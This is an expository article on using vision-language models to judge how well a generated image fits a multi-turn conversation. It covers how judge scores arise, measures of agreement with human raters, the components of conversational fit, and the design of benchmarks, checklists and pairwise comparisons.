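# Vision-language models as judges of whether a generated image fits a conversation

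## Background: vision-language models, judges and measures of agreement

Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and produce text. Researchers often use them to grade pictures made by other models. Suppose a user and a chatbot work on a children's story for six turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. In the first turn, the user describes the hero, a grey cat with one white paw. In the third, the user moves the story from a farm to a harbour at night. In the sixth, the user writes "now draw the opening scene", and an image model, the generator, produces a grey cat on a lamplit quay, but all four paws are grey. A researcher then gives a VLM the whole conversation and the picture, with an instruction to rate how well the picture fits the conversation from 1 to 5, and the VLM gives it a 4.

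A VLM in this role is a judge, and the 4 is a single score, meaning a number given to one picture on its own. Researchers average many such scores to decide which generator is better, so it matters where a 4 comes from and how anyone could tell that it is wrong.

### How a picture and a conversation become a score

A VLM has a visual encoder, a language model and some mechanism that connects them (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). The usual kind of encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. It then mixes information between patches, so each vector also reflects what surrounds its patch. The language model processes the resulting vectors, called visual tokens, together with the text tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

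*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 in all. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens. Each token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, and a small detail such as a cat's paw might fill less than one square.

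From there the VLM works like any other language model, assigning a probability to every possible next token given everything before it. In Vo's notation, the probability of an answer t₁, …, tₙ is the product of p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v) over all its tokens, where v is the set of visual tokens. A score is one of those answer tokens. When the model reaches it, it might assign a probability of 0.02 to "2", 0.13 to "3", 0.55 to "4" and 0.30 to "5".

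The score a researcher sees depends on how the software reads those probabilities. If it takes the most likely token, the answer is 4 every time. If it samples, the same picture gets a 5 in about three runs out of ten. Most early judges used one of these two methods, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), although the model produces a distribution over scores. The probability-weighted mean, here 4.13, keeps more of that distribution and helps avoid ties. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, scored text summaries with this kind of mean and found that the digits 1 to 5 always had at least 99.97% of the probability, so ignoring all other tokens lost almost nothing.

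A yes-or-no question works the same way. VQAScore, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), gives a model an image and a text, asks whether the image shows what the text describes, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. If a judge writes its reasons before the number, those words become part of the input for the score token and can change that token's probabilities.

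### What the judges replaced

For some years the usual automatic measure was CLIPScore, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed for rating captions of photographs. Others later used it on generated pictures. It rests on CLIP, a pair of networks that learned from 400 million images and their captions on the web. One network turns the image into a single vector v, the other turns the caption into a single vector c, and the score is

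CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0),

where cos(c, v) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The 2.5 only stretches the range, because the cosines seldom rose above 0.4 in practice.

CLIPScore worked well on short, literal captions, better than older measures that needed human-written captions for comparison. It did much worse when a good caption depended on information the image didn't show. On pairs of captions for news photographs, Hessel and colleagues found that CLIPScore matched annotators' choices 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. METEOR, an older measure of word overlap, reached 93%, though the test suits it because annotators had to pick the caption closer to the published one. For one photograph of a room, CLIPScore gave the higher score to "The dining room at Elle Decor", while annotators chose the caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York,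 whose house tour was the reason the picture ran.

A conversation is full of reasons of that sort. CLIP's text network also accepts at most 77 tokens. Yang and Lin's *Toward Automatic Relevance Judgment using Vision–Language Models for Image–Text Retrieval Evaluation* gives this limit as the reason CLIP is poorly suited to long contexts. The story about the cat would exceed the limit within a turn or two. The last message, "now draw the opening scene", would fit, but it mentions neither the cat nor the harbour. A short summary of the conversation would only partly solve this, because CLIP-style measures behave like bag-of-words matchers, as Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) point out in *DEPICT*. These measures register which words occur but are poor at capturing how the words combine, so they do not distinguish well between a grey cat with a white paw and a white cat with a grey paw.

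Ramos and colleagues also measured the gap on GenAI-Bench, a set of generated images with human ratings. CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 0.17 with the human ratings, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no correlation. VQAScore running on Qwen3.5-27B, a recent open VLM, reached 0.70. On two other sets, CLIPScore reached 0.30 and 0.06, while VQAScore reached 0.74 and 0.66, respectively. All three sets pair each image with a single prompt, so the results show that VLMs are better at matching pictures to text, but they don't show how well VLMs follow a conversation.

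People can follow one, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) call human rating "exceptionally slow and costly" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They needed 58 raters, mostly graduate students, for about 3,000 votes. By contrast, Yang and Lin spent around $150, or about a cent and a half per pair, on GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM of the time, for an experiment with 9,818 pairs of image and text.

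The use of models as judges began with text. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare chatbots' answers. Ties aside, it agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. GPT-4 lost track of earlier replies when each turn came in a separate prompt, but showing it the full conversation in one prompt largely fixed this. *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to generated and edited images. Its best judge had a rank correlation of about 0.40 with people, against roughly 0.45 between one person and another. *Prometheus-Vision* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first open VLM built specifically for judging, trained on 150,000 examples of feedback and scores that GPT-4V had written. A month later, *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven VLMs. The best,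 GPT-4V, had a correlation of only 0.49 with people on scores from 1 to 5, but picked the same winner as people in 77% of pairs when ties were left out. In these last two studies, the VLMs graded written answers about images rather than the images themselves. The models in all four studies are long out of date.

### Measures of agreement

Percentages and correlations like these are easy to misread, as an invented example shows. A person and a judge each score ten images from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more from either counts as a pass.

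| Image | Person | Judge | Person passes it? | Judge passes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | no | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | no | yes |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | yes | yes |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | yes | yes |

Exact agreement is the share of items on which both give the same score. Here it is 0%.

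Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. It uses the difference between each score and its rater's average (3.1 for the person, 4.1 for the judge). The numerator is the sum, over all images, of the product of the two raters' differences. The denominator is the square root of the product of the two raters' sums of squared differences. Each of the judge's scores is the person's score plus one, so the differences are identical, all three sums are 4.9, and the correlation is 4.9 / 4.9 = 1.

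Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, with tied items sharing an average rank. It is also 1 here. Spearman and Pearson differ when a judge keeps the order but distorts the spacing between scores. If the judge had given images 3 and 8 a score of 1 and left the other scores unchanged, Spearman would still be 1, but Pearson would drop to 0.94.

So this judge ranks the images perfectly but gets every score wrong. It is reliable for picking the three best images, but not for reporting how many earned at least a 4, because its scores would give a count of eight where the person counted three.

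The pass column holds a different trap. The person passes eight images and the judge passes all ten, so they agree on eight, which is 80% and sounds respectable. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

By chance, both would pass an image with probability 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8, and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0 = 0. Chance agreement is therefore 0.8, and κ = (0.8 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0. A judge could get the same result by passing every image without looking at it. If the person had passed five images and failed five, and the judge had agreed on four of each, raw agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the images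 were good.

The judge in the table is still useful, because its scores separate the images that the person passes from those the person fails, but its pass mark is too low. With a pass mark of 4 instead of 3, it passes exactly the images that the person passes, and kappa rises from 0 to 1.

Something similar may have happened in Yang and Lin's experiment. Assessors at NIST, the American standards agency, had sorted existing Wikipedia images into three levels of relevance to a section of an article, and GPT-4V labelled the same pairs. Its labels matched the assessors' on 4,398 of the 9,775 pairs in the published comparison, or 45%. Chance alone would give about 40%, so kappa was only 0.08. Yet when Yang and Lin ranked sixteen image-search systems using GPT-4V's labels, the order had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 to 0.59 with the order from human labels, depending on the search measure. Mistakes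 about single images presumably cancel out partly in a system's average. The low kappa is also partly due to how Yang and Lin turned GPT-4V's ratings, on a scale of 1 to 100, into levels. They split the ratings at the median and the 75th percentile, while the assessors had put 61% of the pairs in the lowest level.

### Repeating itself, matching people, measuring the right thing

All of these measures compare a judge's scores with another rater's. They do not test whether the judge would give the same score again, or whether that score reflects how well the image fits the conversation.

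Repeatability can be tested without people, by asking the judge about the same picture again and checking whether it still gives a 4. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking a judge's own consistency, including under changes in the prompt, before any comparison with humans. That order makes sense, since scores that vary at random cannot match anyone's very well. But a repeatable judge can still be wrong, as one that answered "4" to everything would be. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) sets out the standard distinction from measurement theory, in which random error is a problem of reliability and systematic error a problem of validity. The extra point in the table is a systematic error, so repeating the question would not expose it.

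A reliability figure can reflect the responses being judged more than the judge. For example, KR-20, a statistic from exam scoring, can be computed from one judge's yes-or-no verdicts on a list of criteria. In an example from *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), KR-20 was 0.52, and a scorer that made no errors would have got the same value.

The same judge can seem decent or worthless depending on which people's ratings a report compares it with. Narayanan compared one judge with two groups, three experts and five crowdworkers, who had separately rated 1,600 text summaries. Across four qualities, such as coherence and relevance, the judge's correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since each one's ratings had a correlation of more than 0.6 with the average of the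 other four. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so the low correlation was not due to a flaw in the judge.

The remaining question is whether a judge's score tracks the right thing. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) test whether a judge's verdict stays the same when an edit changes nothing relevant, and whether it moves when a small edit changes something that matters. They tested seven judges on text. At high levels of stability, the judges scored 0.945 on the first requirement and 0.319 on the second. These figures shouldn't be assumed to hold for images, but the test is easy to apply to them. Making the street lamps on the quay slightly brighter should leave the score at 4, while painting one of the cat's paws white, the one detail the user specified in the first turn, should raise it. If the score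 stays at 4 both times, the judge has missed that detail. A high correlation with human ratings would not rule out this failure, because the human raters might have forgotten the paw too.

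## What it means for an image to fit a conversation

Fit is how well a generated image suits the conversation before it, including facts and requests from earlier turns. It has at least six parts, and an image can do well on some and badly on others. If the conversation describes a cat with a white paw, a judge should clearly notice whether the image shows it. It is harder to say what the judge should do when the paw is right but the mood is wrong, or when the user only wanted to discuss a story's plot.

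### The parts of fit

Suppose the user with the children's story had also asked in the second turn for every picture to be a watercolour. The table gives an example of failure for each part.

| Part | What it requires | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Need for an image | At this point the user wants a picture, not just words | The user asks what to call the cat and gets a painting of it |
| Relevance | The picture has something to do with the subject | The user says "add any picture you like" and gets a bowl of fruit |
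| Consistency | The picture contradicts nothing that is true in the conversation | The quay is in bright sunlight |
| Carrying over | The picture keeps to standing instructions and to the look of earlier pictures | The right scene, but as a photograph |
| Obeying the latest request | The picture does what the last message asks | A watercolour of the closing scene |
| Tone | The mood suits the conversation | The opening scene in the style of a horror poster |

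The parts overlap somewhat. An irrelevant picture usually fails to meet the latest request too, although the bowl of fruit contradicts nothing in the story. The white paw is a fact about the hero, but it also carries over to new pictures, as the watercolour instruction does. A fact only limits what a picture may show, so a close-up of the cat's face can leave out the paws, whereas the watercolour instruction applies to every picture, whatever is in it.

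Even the latest request can be impossible to judge without the earlier turns. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a dataset and benchmark for editing an image over several turns, describes three ways a message can depend on earlier ones: a rule from an earlier message may still apply, a word such as "it" may refer to an object from an earlier turn, or a message such as "a bit more" may only make sense after a fuller instruction. Most multi-turn benchmarks avoid these dependencies, according to *Edit-R2* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026), because the preceding image and the current instruction are enough to solve each turn. A benchmark can therefore have many turns and still do little to test whether an image fits the conversation.

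### Prompt matching, image quality and resemblance

Matching a single prompt is a much weaker requirement than fitting a conversation. The opening scene of any story matches the prompt "now draw the opening scene". Some chat systems therefore rewrite the conversation as one full prompt for the image model, but the rewrite can omit details. If the user said earlier that a grey character has one white paw and the rewrite leaves that out, the image can match its prompt and still show four grey paws.

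A model can even get better at following instructions while getting worse at preserving earlier content. In *Omni IIE Bench* (2026), a test of image-editing models, models often followed instructions better in multi-turn dialogues than in single-turn ones, because each turn's instructions were shorter and easier. But every model preserved the background substantially less well in multi-turn dialogues, mainly because errors built up from turn to turn.

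An image can also look good without fitting the conversation. MTEdit uses a VLM to score instruction following and consistency from 0 to 10, and two separate models to rate visual quality from 0 to 5. For Lance, one of the image models tested, the quality score barely changed, from 4.18 after the first edit to 4.11 after the eighth, while the instruction-following score fell from 8.20 to 0.00. The zero is partly due to a strict rule that counts both VLM scores as 0 for the rest of the sequence once either drops below 6. Still, it means that all 100 test sequences had dropped below 6 on at least one of those scores by the eighth edit.

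People don't separate quality and fit so neatly. In *InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers rated conversations containing images on nine dimensions, four for single turns and five for whole conversations. Their ratings of how well image and text agreed correlated with their ratings of visual quality at up to 0.81. Chen and colleagues think people need to see an image clearly before they can judge whether it matches the text. The correlation could also arise because people judge fit more leniently when a picture is attractive, or because weak generators are bad at both.

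Fit can also be confused with resemblance to a reference image, such as the photo a person actually sent in a real chat, or the starting image in an editing session. The photo from the chat is only one acceptable answer, since two quite different grey cats could fit the story equally well. In an editing session, a model that returned the starting image untouched would presumably score highest on resemblance. Ye and colleagues tested models on 720 three-turn sessions and measured, among other things, consistency with the starting image. In the third turn, Qwen-Image-Edit, which has no built-in way to read a session's history, scored 72 on consistency and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 61. But among sessions that had gone well until then, Qwen-Image-Edit carried out the latest instruction in only 25%, against 62% for GPT-Image-1.

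### How researchers have worded the question

Few researchers have tried to define a scale for how well an image fits a whole conversation. For *MDSEval*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) needed conversations with shared photos to test summaries. One of their two sources replaces some messages with photos of similar meaning, which can easily create mismatches. They therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each conversation from 1 to 5 for consistency with its photos. Together with other filters, this cut 57,000 conversations to about 3,000. In their prompt's example of a conflict, the conversation mentions a pregnant mother but the photo shows parents with a child, even though the baby has not been born yet.

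The family photo is a good example because it is right on topic, so a measure of topical similarity would probably score it highly. The scale is less clear. A score of 1 means "Serious conflict or completely irrelevant", while 5 means "No conflict or very relevant". Taken literally, these definitions give the photo both scores, since it is very relevant and in serious conflict with the conversation. A picture of a bowl of fruit would also get both, since it is completely irrelevant but conflicts with nothing. Claude presumably applied the scale as Liu and colleagues intended, but someone who sees only a 1 cannot tell whether it was given for conflict or for irrelevance.

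The example also assumes that the child in the photo is not an older brother or sister. If the child is, there is no conflict. The model receives a description of the photo instead of the photo itself, so it can only detect conflicts that the description mentions.

Mishra, Budagam and colleagues (2026), in *Router-Suggest*, worked on software that completes a chat message while the user is typing it. They wanted conversations in which the image helps to predict what comes next, so they had GPT-4V rate how much each image contributed:

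- 1: the image contradicts or misleads the conversation
- 2: nobody acknowledges the image
- 3: the image is loosely relevant, but the conversation makes sense without it
- 4: the image adds context and someone refers to it, but it is not crucial
- 5: the conversation would not make sense without the image

They kept only images with a 4 or 5, which removed more than 66% of the samples. The scale ranks misleading images below ignored ones, which improves on the MDSEval scale, which groups conflict with irrelevance. But it measures how much the conversation uses an image more than how well the image fits, because GPT-4V is given the conversation from the image onwards, including up to three later messages. A perfect picture of the cat on the quay, followed by a new topic, would get a 2. A picture of a dog could get a 1 for contradicting the story, or a 5 because the next message, "that's a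 dog", makes no sense without it. A judge also often has to score a picture before anyone has replied to it.

*DialogGen* (2024), an older system, first checks whether the user wanted a picture or a text reply, which the other two do not. Its benchmark has 9,957 three-turn conversations, and the first measure is how often a model replies with the right kind of output. After text-only input in the third turn, a version of DialogGen trained without the benchmark's training conversations was right 99% of the time when the user wanted a picture, but only 65% of the time when the user wanted text. NExT-GPT, an earlier system, was right 96% of the time for text and 17% for pictures, partly because it could also answer with sound or video. The final version of DialogGen was right 97% of the time on average.

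The second measure scores the picture itself. GPT-4 turns the conversation into simple questions about what the picture should show, a smaller model answers them from the picture, and the score is the average probability of the correct answers. In one example, the user shares a picture of an oven, asks what it is for, and then writes "What if you change the color of the oven", suggesting silver. The five questions include whether there is an oven in the picture and whether it is silver. None of them covers whether it is still the same oven, which carrying over would require. Another is whether the shot is panoramic, which the user never mentioned. Even the need for an image is debatable, since someone planning a kitchen might write the same sentence to get advice.

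### Hard examples

Suppose a user is designing a poster for a café and says in the second turn that the awning must be red. In the third turn, the generator adds a bicycle as requested but turns the awning green. In the fourth, the user asks for a lantern by the door, and the generator adds one and changes nothing else, so the awning is still green. How good is the fourth picture?

Published scoring rules can give the same picture very different scores. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) tells the judge to focus on the last request and compare the new picture with the one immediately before it. The judge may consider earlier turns as context, but the picture could still get full marks because the lantern is there and the rest is unchanged. *IMUG-Bench* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives each picture a list of points, some about what should change and some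 about what should stay the same. The judge scores each point from 0 to 5, and the picture's score is the total divided by the maximum. With five points, the picture gets 0 for the awning and 5 for each of the others, which makes 20 out of 25, or 0.8. Under the MTEdit rule, the green awning could already have pushed a score below 6 in the third turn, and the fourth picture would then get 0.

Generators do make this mistake. Ye and colleagues gave some of their sessions a rule such as "all added objects must be red". In one example they show, every model except their own ignores the rule by the third turn. They also score "global awareness", which is whether a picture follows such rules and correctly resolves references to earlier turns. For most models, this score is only a few points below the score for following the latest instruction, but in the third turn VINCIE scored 27% on global awareness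 and 44% on the latest instruction. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-5 Image Mini's average score for pictures fell from 94.3 in the first turn to 54.8 in the sixth. Later turns contain different tasks, so forgetting may not explain the whole drop.

Under the definition above, the fourth poster fits badly because the awning is no longer red, and that remains a mistake until the awning is red again or the user changes their mind. If the user had said "make it all black and white" before the fourth poster, a red awning would be the mistake. Ye and colleagues also note that some earlier requirements persist while later instructions override others. So an image has to fit only the requirements that still hold in the conversation.

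Sarcasm makes fit harder to judge. Suppose a user writes that the bus never came and their shoes are soaked, then adds "lovely weather", and the chatbot replies with a picture of a sunny beach. If the chatbot took the remark literally, the picture contradicts the facts and misses the tone. But a friend might send the same picture as a joke, meaning the contradiction to be funny. A judge therefore has to rely on the text around the picture, which sometimes isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. In speech, tone of voice may be the only sign of sarcasm. The user also may not have wanted a picture at all.

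An image can also fit a conversation symbolically. For example, someone describes over several turns how they cleared out their late father's workshop, then asks for a picture to go with what they wrote. The generator produces an empty chair by a window in evening light. A checklist of questions about the picture, taken from the conversation, would probably fail it on most items, because the conversation mentioned neither a chair nor a window. A literal picture of the father at his workbench would pass, but the generator would have to invent his face, which could be far worse for the person who asked.

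Relevance therefore has to include shared meaning as well as shared objects. But a clever enough explanation can then make almost any picture relevant. Consistency and tone still rule out some pictures. If the father drowned, a calm sea at sunset is probably a bad choice, however peaceful it looks.

### When the model is free to choose

Each of these examples contains a request or fact that an image can satisfy or violate. When a person tells a model to make whatever it likes, the conversation has few such requests or facts.

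In one informal experiment, a writer told language models that they were the artists, with no client to satisfy, and asked for albums with a visual style for each song's music video. Claude Opus 4.6 chose to write ten songs about thresholds, including one about a cell that dies for the good of the organism. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote six songs that follow a VHS tape from being put into the player to static. The writer thought Claude's songs all had much the same contemplative mood, while each of Gemini's had its own.

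Suppose the video for the song about the dying cell shows a tree shedding its leaves in soft light. One viewer says this makes death pretty and avoids the subject. Another says it does address the subject, because the tree gives up its leaves to survive the winter. Both have watched carefully, and both may be right. When raters disagree about the red awning, by contrast, at least one of them has usually overlooked or misread something. This difference matters when checking a judge against human ratings.

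Prompts that give a model free choice usually still set some requirements. The prompt for the albums asked for a distinct mood for each track and advised against complex human faces in the videos. A judge can check both, and the complaint about Claude's album has some merit on mood. A judge could also ask the model to state beforehand what it intends to make, then compare the result with that statement. This gives the judge a definite standard, but it turns the task back into matching a prompt, and a dull picture that follows a dull plan would get full marks.

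### One number or several

If fit has six parts, a single score doesn't show which ones the judge based it on. One picture of the cat might get a 3 because the paws are grey and another because it looks like a horror poster, and the developer would need to fix different things. The judge also has to weigh the parts against each other, using weights that nobody sees and that may change from one picture to the next.

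An average can hide large differences between models, even when its weights are known. Ye and colleagues report the plain average of their three measures. In the third turn, OmniGen averaged 42 and Qwen-Image-Edit 39, so they look similar. But OmniGen scored 41 for the latest instruction, 47 for consistency with the starting image and 37 for global awareness, while Qwen-Image-Edit scored 25, 72 and 21. Someone who wants small, careful changes to a photo and someone who wants a model that keeps following their rules should probably choose different models.

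A reasonable objection to rating the parts separately is that the user receives a whole picture, and how much a fault matters depends on the case. A wrong colour ruins a poster in a company's brand colours but hardly matters in a quick sketch, and no fixed set of weights captures that. The empty chair might do badly on several parts and still be the best picture anyone could have sent. Separate ratings may also partly repeat one general impression, as the correlation of 0.81 in InterMT suggests.

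Which of these is more convincing depends on what the score is for. An overall impression is close to what a company needs if it wants to know which of two pictures its users would rather receive. But an overall score is weak evidence that a new generator remembers what users said five turns ago, because prettier pictures could also raise it. To support that claim, the company needs a separate score for how well images carry over details from earlier turns.

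## How a judge is set up: single scores, comparisons and checklists

Scoring details carried over from earlier in the conversation separately requires a judge designed for that purpose. The designer has to choose what the judge sees, state the criteria, decide whether the judge gives its reasons before or after its verdict, and combine many verdicts into one number. Each choice can hide an error that later steps can't detect.

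### What the judge sees

The fullest input is the whole conversation, with every earlier image in its place, followed by the new image. Only this input is certain to contain everything the user asked for. But the judge has to find the relevant details and detect when a later instruction cancels an earlier one. Long conversations also take more compute. Thirty earlier images would add 7,680 visual tokens for Gemma 3, and far more for a model that keeps finer detail.

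If the judge were given only the last message, it would have no basis for marking the cat's four grey paws as wrong. That is fine for testing whether a generator obeys the latest request, but the score would not measure its memory of earlier messages.

Some researchers give the judge captions instead of images, because a text-only model is cheaper or because there are too many images to show. Suppose the conversation is about a grey cat with one white paw, but the new picture shows a cat with four grey paws. If the caption is "A grey cat stands on a lamplit quay at night", it is accurate but omits the paws, so even a very capable judge could not detect the mistake. Captions of earlier pictures lose information too, since "a grey cat with one white paw" describes thousands of cats and doesn't establish whether two pictures show the same one. Worse, a captioning model that has been given the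 conversation could report a white paw that is mentioned there but absent from the picture.

DialogGen first works out questions from the conversation, then has a model answer them from the picture. This is safer than relying on a general caption, which might leave out details such as the colour of each paw.

*YANAMI* (Wang, Nong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 multi-turn dialogues. To decide whether a new picture matches the dialogue, the judge receives that picture, a target picture that shows the expected result, and a list of pass-or-fail checks, but not the dialogue itself. A language model drafted the checks from the dialogue, and three annotators reviewed and corrected them.

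This makes the judge's task much easier, but its verdicts can only be as good as the checks and the target. If the annotators forgot the white paw and the target also has four grey paws, the judge can't detect the omission. Although the prompt allows variations that don't affect a check, a target picture works better for a precise edit, such as a new colour for an awning, than for an open request that many different pictures could satisfy.

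Scores also depend on which earlier pictures the generator works from. In the main YANAMI test, correct pictures replace the generator's own earlier ones, so an early mistake can't spoil later turns. When generators worked from their own earlier pictures, as they always do in real use, scores fell by 5.16% for BAGEL, an open model that handles both text and images, and by 3.77% for Qwen-Edit.

### Stating the criteria

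Most recent benchmarks give the judge a list of criteria for each picture, rather than just a question about how well it fits. Small differences in wording can change the verdict.

*MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro to write yes-or-no questions for each test case. The prompt requires that "yes" always mean success, that each question cover one criterion, and that questions avoid matters of taste. The second rule prevents questions such as "Does the cat have one white paw and stand on a quay?", which have no clear answer when only half is true. YANAMI instead allows a check to have several conditions, and the check passes only if the picture meets all of them.

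YANAMI also marks a check as failed if the judge cannot verify it from the picture. This makes sense for something the user asked to see, but it would penalise a close-up of the cat's face for not showing the white paw. A better check would be "If all four paws are visible, is exactly one white?"

### From an answer to an average

A judge's written reasons can influence its verdict only if it writes them first. Doing so can help, since the judge may list what the user asked for and compare each item with the picture. But a mistake in the reasons can also carry over into the verdict. If the user asked for a cat with one white paw and the judge wrongly writes that the picture shows one, it is likely to give a high score.

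If the judge gives its verdict first, the reasons that follow may only justify it. Wang and colleagues chose this order for YANAMI, with one short reason after the verdicts. They also turned off the judge's explicit reasoning and set the temperature to 0, which makes the software take the most likely token each time. The short reason is useful to a person looking for mistakes, but it is weak evidence of how the judge reached its verdicts. Which order works better probably depends on the judge and the task, so it makes sense to try both on pictures that people have already rated.

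Software then has to extract the verdict from the judge's reply. If a judge writes "I would give this a 4 rather than a 5", a program that takes the last number records a 5. A fixed format avoids this but can fail in other ways. The YANAMI judge returns a bare list of true and false values in the order of the checks. If it skipped the third check, every later value would be matched to the wrong check. Comparing the number of values with the number of checks would catch that error, but it wouldn't catch two values in the wrong order.

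Scoring also needs a rule for pictures that a model fails to produce. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 produced 948 valid pictures for YANAMI, and a content filter rejected four more requests. Wang and colleagues left those four out of the average. Counting them as zeros would have lowered the model's overall score by less than half a point, but the choice would matter a lot for a generator whose filter rejected one request in ten.

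The final average can reverse the order of two generators. For models that can answer questions, YANAMI's overall score is 40% answers about the dialogue, 40% consistency of the pictures with the dialogue, and 20% visual quality. For models that only produce images, it is 60% consistency and 40% quality. In the visual reasoning scenario, FLUX.2, which only produces images, beat BAGEL on both consistency (49.0 to 47.0) and quality (68.2 to 59.9). But BAGEL's overall score was higher (62.06 to 56.68) because it did well on the questions, so someone choosing an image generator by overall score would get the one whose pictures scored lower.

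### Single scores and pairwise comparisons

A single score takes one judgment per picture. A new generator can be added to the ranking later without rejudging the old pictures, and a well-defined scale can show that every generator is bad. However, two pictures with the same score may differ in ways that users would notice.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees the conversation and two pictures, then picks the better one or calls a tie. This works well when the differences are small. If the conversation describes a cat with a white paw, two pictures of the cat might both get a 4 when scored separately, but the one with the white paw should win when the judge sees them side by side.

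A comparison gives only a relative result, though. If two café posters both have a green awning where the user asked for red, the judge may pick the one with the nicer lantern. A generator could win 90% of its comparisons and still get the awning wrong every time. Comparisons also require many more judgments as generators are added, since ten generators form 45 pairs per conversation but need only ten single scores. Comparing every generator with one fixed baseline takes fewer judgments, but the results depend on which baseline the researcher chose.

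Comparisons work well for choosing among several attempts. Meng and colleagues had BAGEL make several candidates for each picture and select the best one itself. Its average picture score on IMUG-Bench rose from 54.1 to 58.6 with five candidates, but by only 0.7 with two. A different model gave those scores, and picking at random should have left the average about the same, so BAGEL could to some extent tell its better pictures from its worse ones.

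#### Order effects

The order in which a judge sees the pictures can change its verdict. The MT-Bench study of 2023 tested this on text. The researchers used the same model to generate two similar answers to each question, then had a judge compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict for 65% of the pairs and favoured whichever answer came first for 30%. Claude v1 was consistent for only 24% and favoured the first answer for 75%. Similar answers make this a hard test, and the rates for current VLMs comparing pictures could be very different. They are easy to measure in the same way.

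The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count a win only if the same picture wins both times.

| Winner when A comes first | Winner when B comes first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A wins |
| B | B | B wins |
| A | B | Tie: the judge chose the first picture twice |
| B | A | Tie: the judge chose the second picture twice |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments, to 90 per conversation for ten generators. A tie can then mean either that the pictures are equally good or that the judge is choosing by position. Reporting how many ties came from contradictory verdicts is useful, since a large number suggests that the judge can't tell the pictures apart.

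Asking the judge once, with the pictures in random order, takes less compute than asking in both orders. Suppose generator A wins 70% of comparisons when its picture comes first and 40% when it comes second. Always showing A first would make it seem far ahead, but with a random order its expected win rate is 55%, a much smaller lead. Each verdict still depends partly on the random order, so this method only works for averages over many conversations.

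Neither method removes preferences unrelated to position. A judge biased towards bright colours will pick the brighter picture in both orders.

### What a checklist adds

A checklist breaks the judgment into separate questions. Zheng and colleagues use one to test generators that combine several pictures supplied by the user. Their test involves no conversation, but the problem is similar because the output must match many details from different sources. For a typical case, the prompt specifies 22 to 42 questions on five subjects: following the instruction, matching the supplied pictures, combining them plausibly, avoiding unrequested changes, and image quality.

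Separate scores can show differences that are missing from the overall score. GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream 4.0 had almost the same overall score (77.5 and 77.8), but GPT-Image-1.5 scored higher for following instructions (90.3 against 85.3) and much lower for avoiding unwanted changes (56.8 against 69.7). It more often did what the user asked, but it also changed more of what the user wanted to keep, which in a conversation could be details from earlier turns.

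*TRACE-Bench* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also tests pictures made from several supplied images, but sorts its pass-or-fail questions by the ability they test. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers them after seeing the supplied images and the generated picture. Nano Banana 2, the best generator on average, scored 0.91 for arranging a coherent scene but 0.74 for reproducing details such as a pattern or a pose. Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 scored 0.76 for a coherent scene but only 0.33 for putting a detail on the right object. A picture can therefore look convincing even when the floral pattern meant for the cup is on the tablecloth.

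A failed question identifies an error but not its cause. For 200 TRACE-Bench cases, Wang and colleagues split the request into simpler ones and had the generator Emu3.5 make a new picture for each. They tracked each required element, such as a particular person or pattern, across the simpler requests. About 34% of the elements were right throughout and 10% were wrong throughout. Another 39% were wrong in the full picture but right once the request no longer combined them with other elements from the supplied images. So the generator could usually produce the elements but often failed to combine them.

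The same idea would work for conversations. If the fourth café poster has a green awning, a researcher could put the rule about the red awning and the request for a lantern into a single message and generate the poster again. If the awning is now red, the generator probably failed to carry the rule over from the earlier message, but if it is still green, the cause may be something else.

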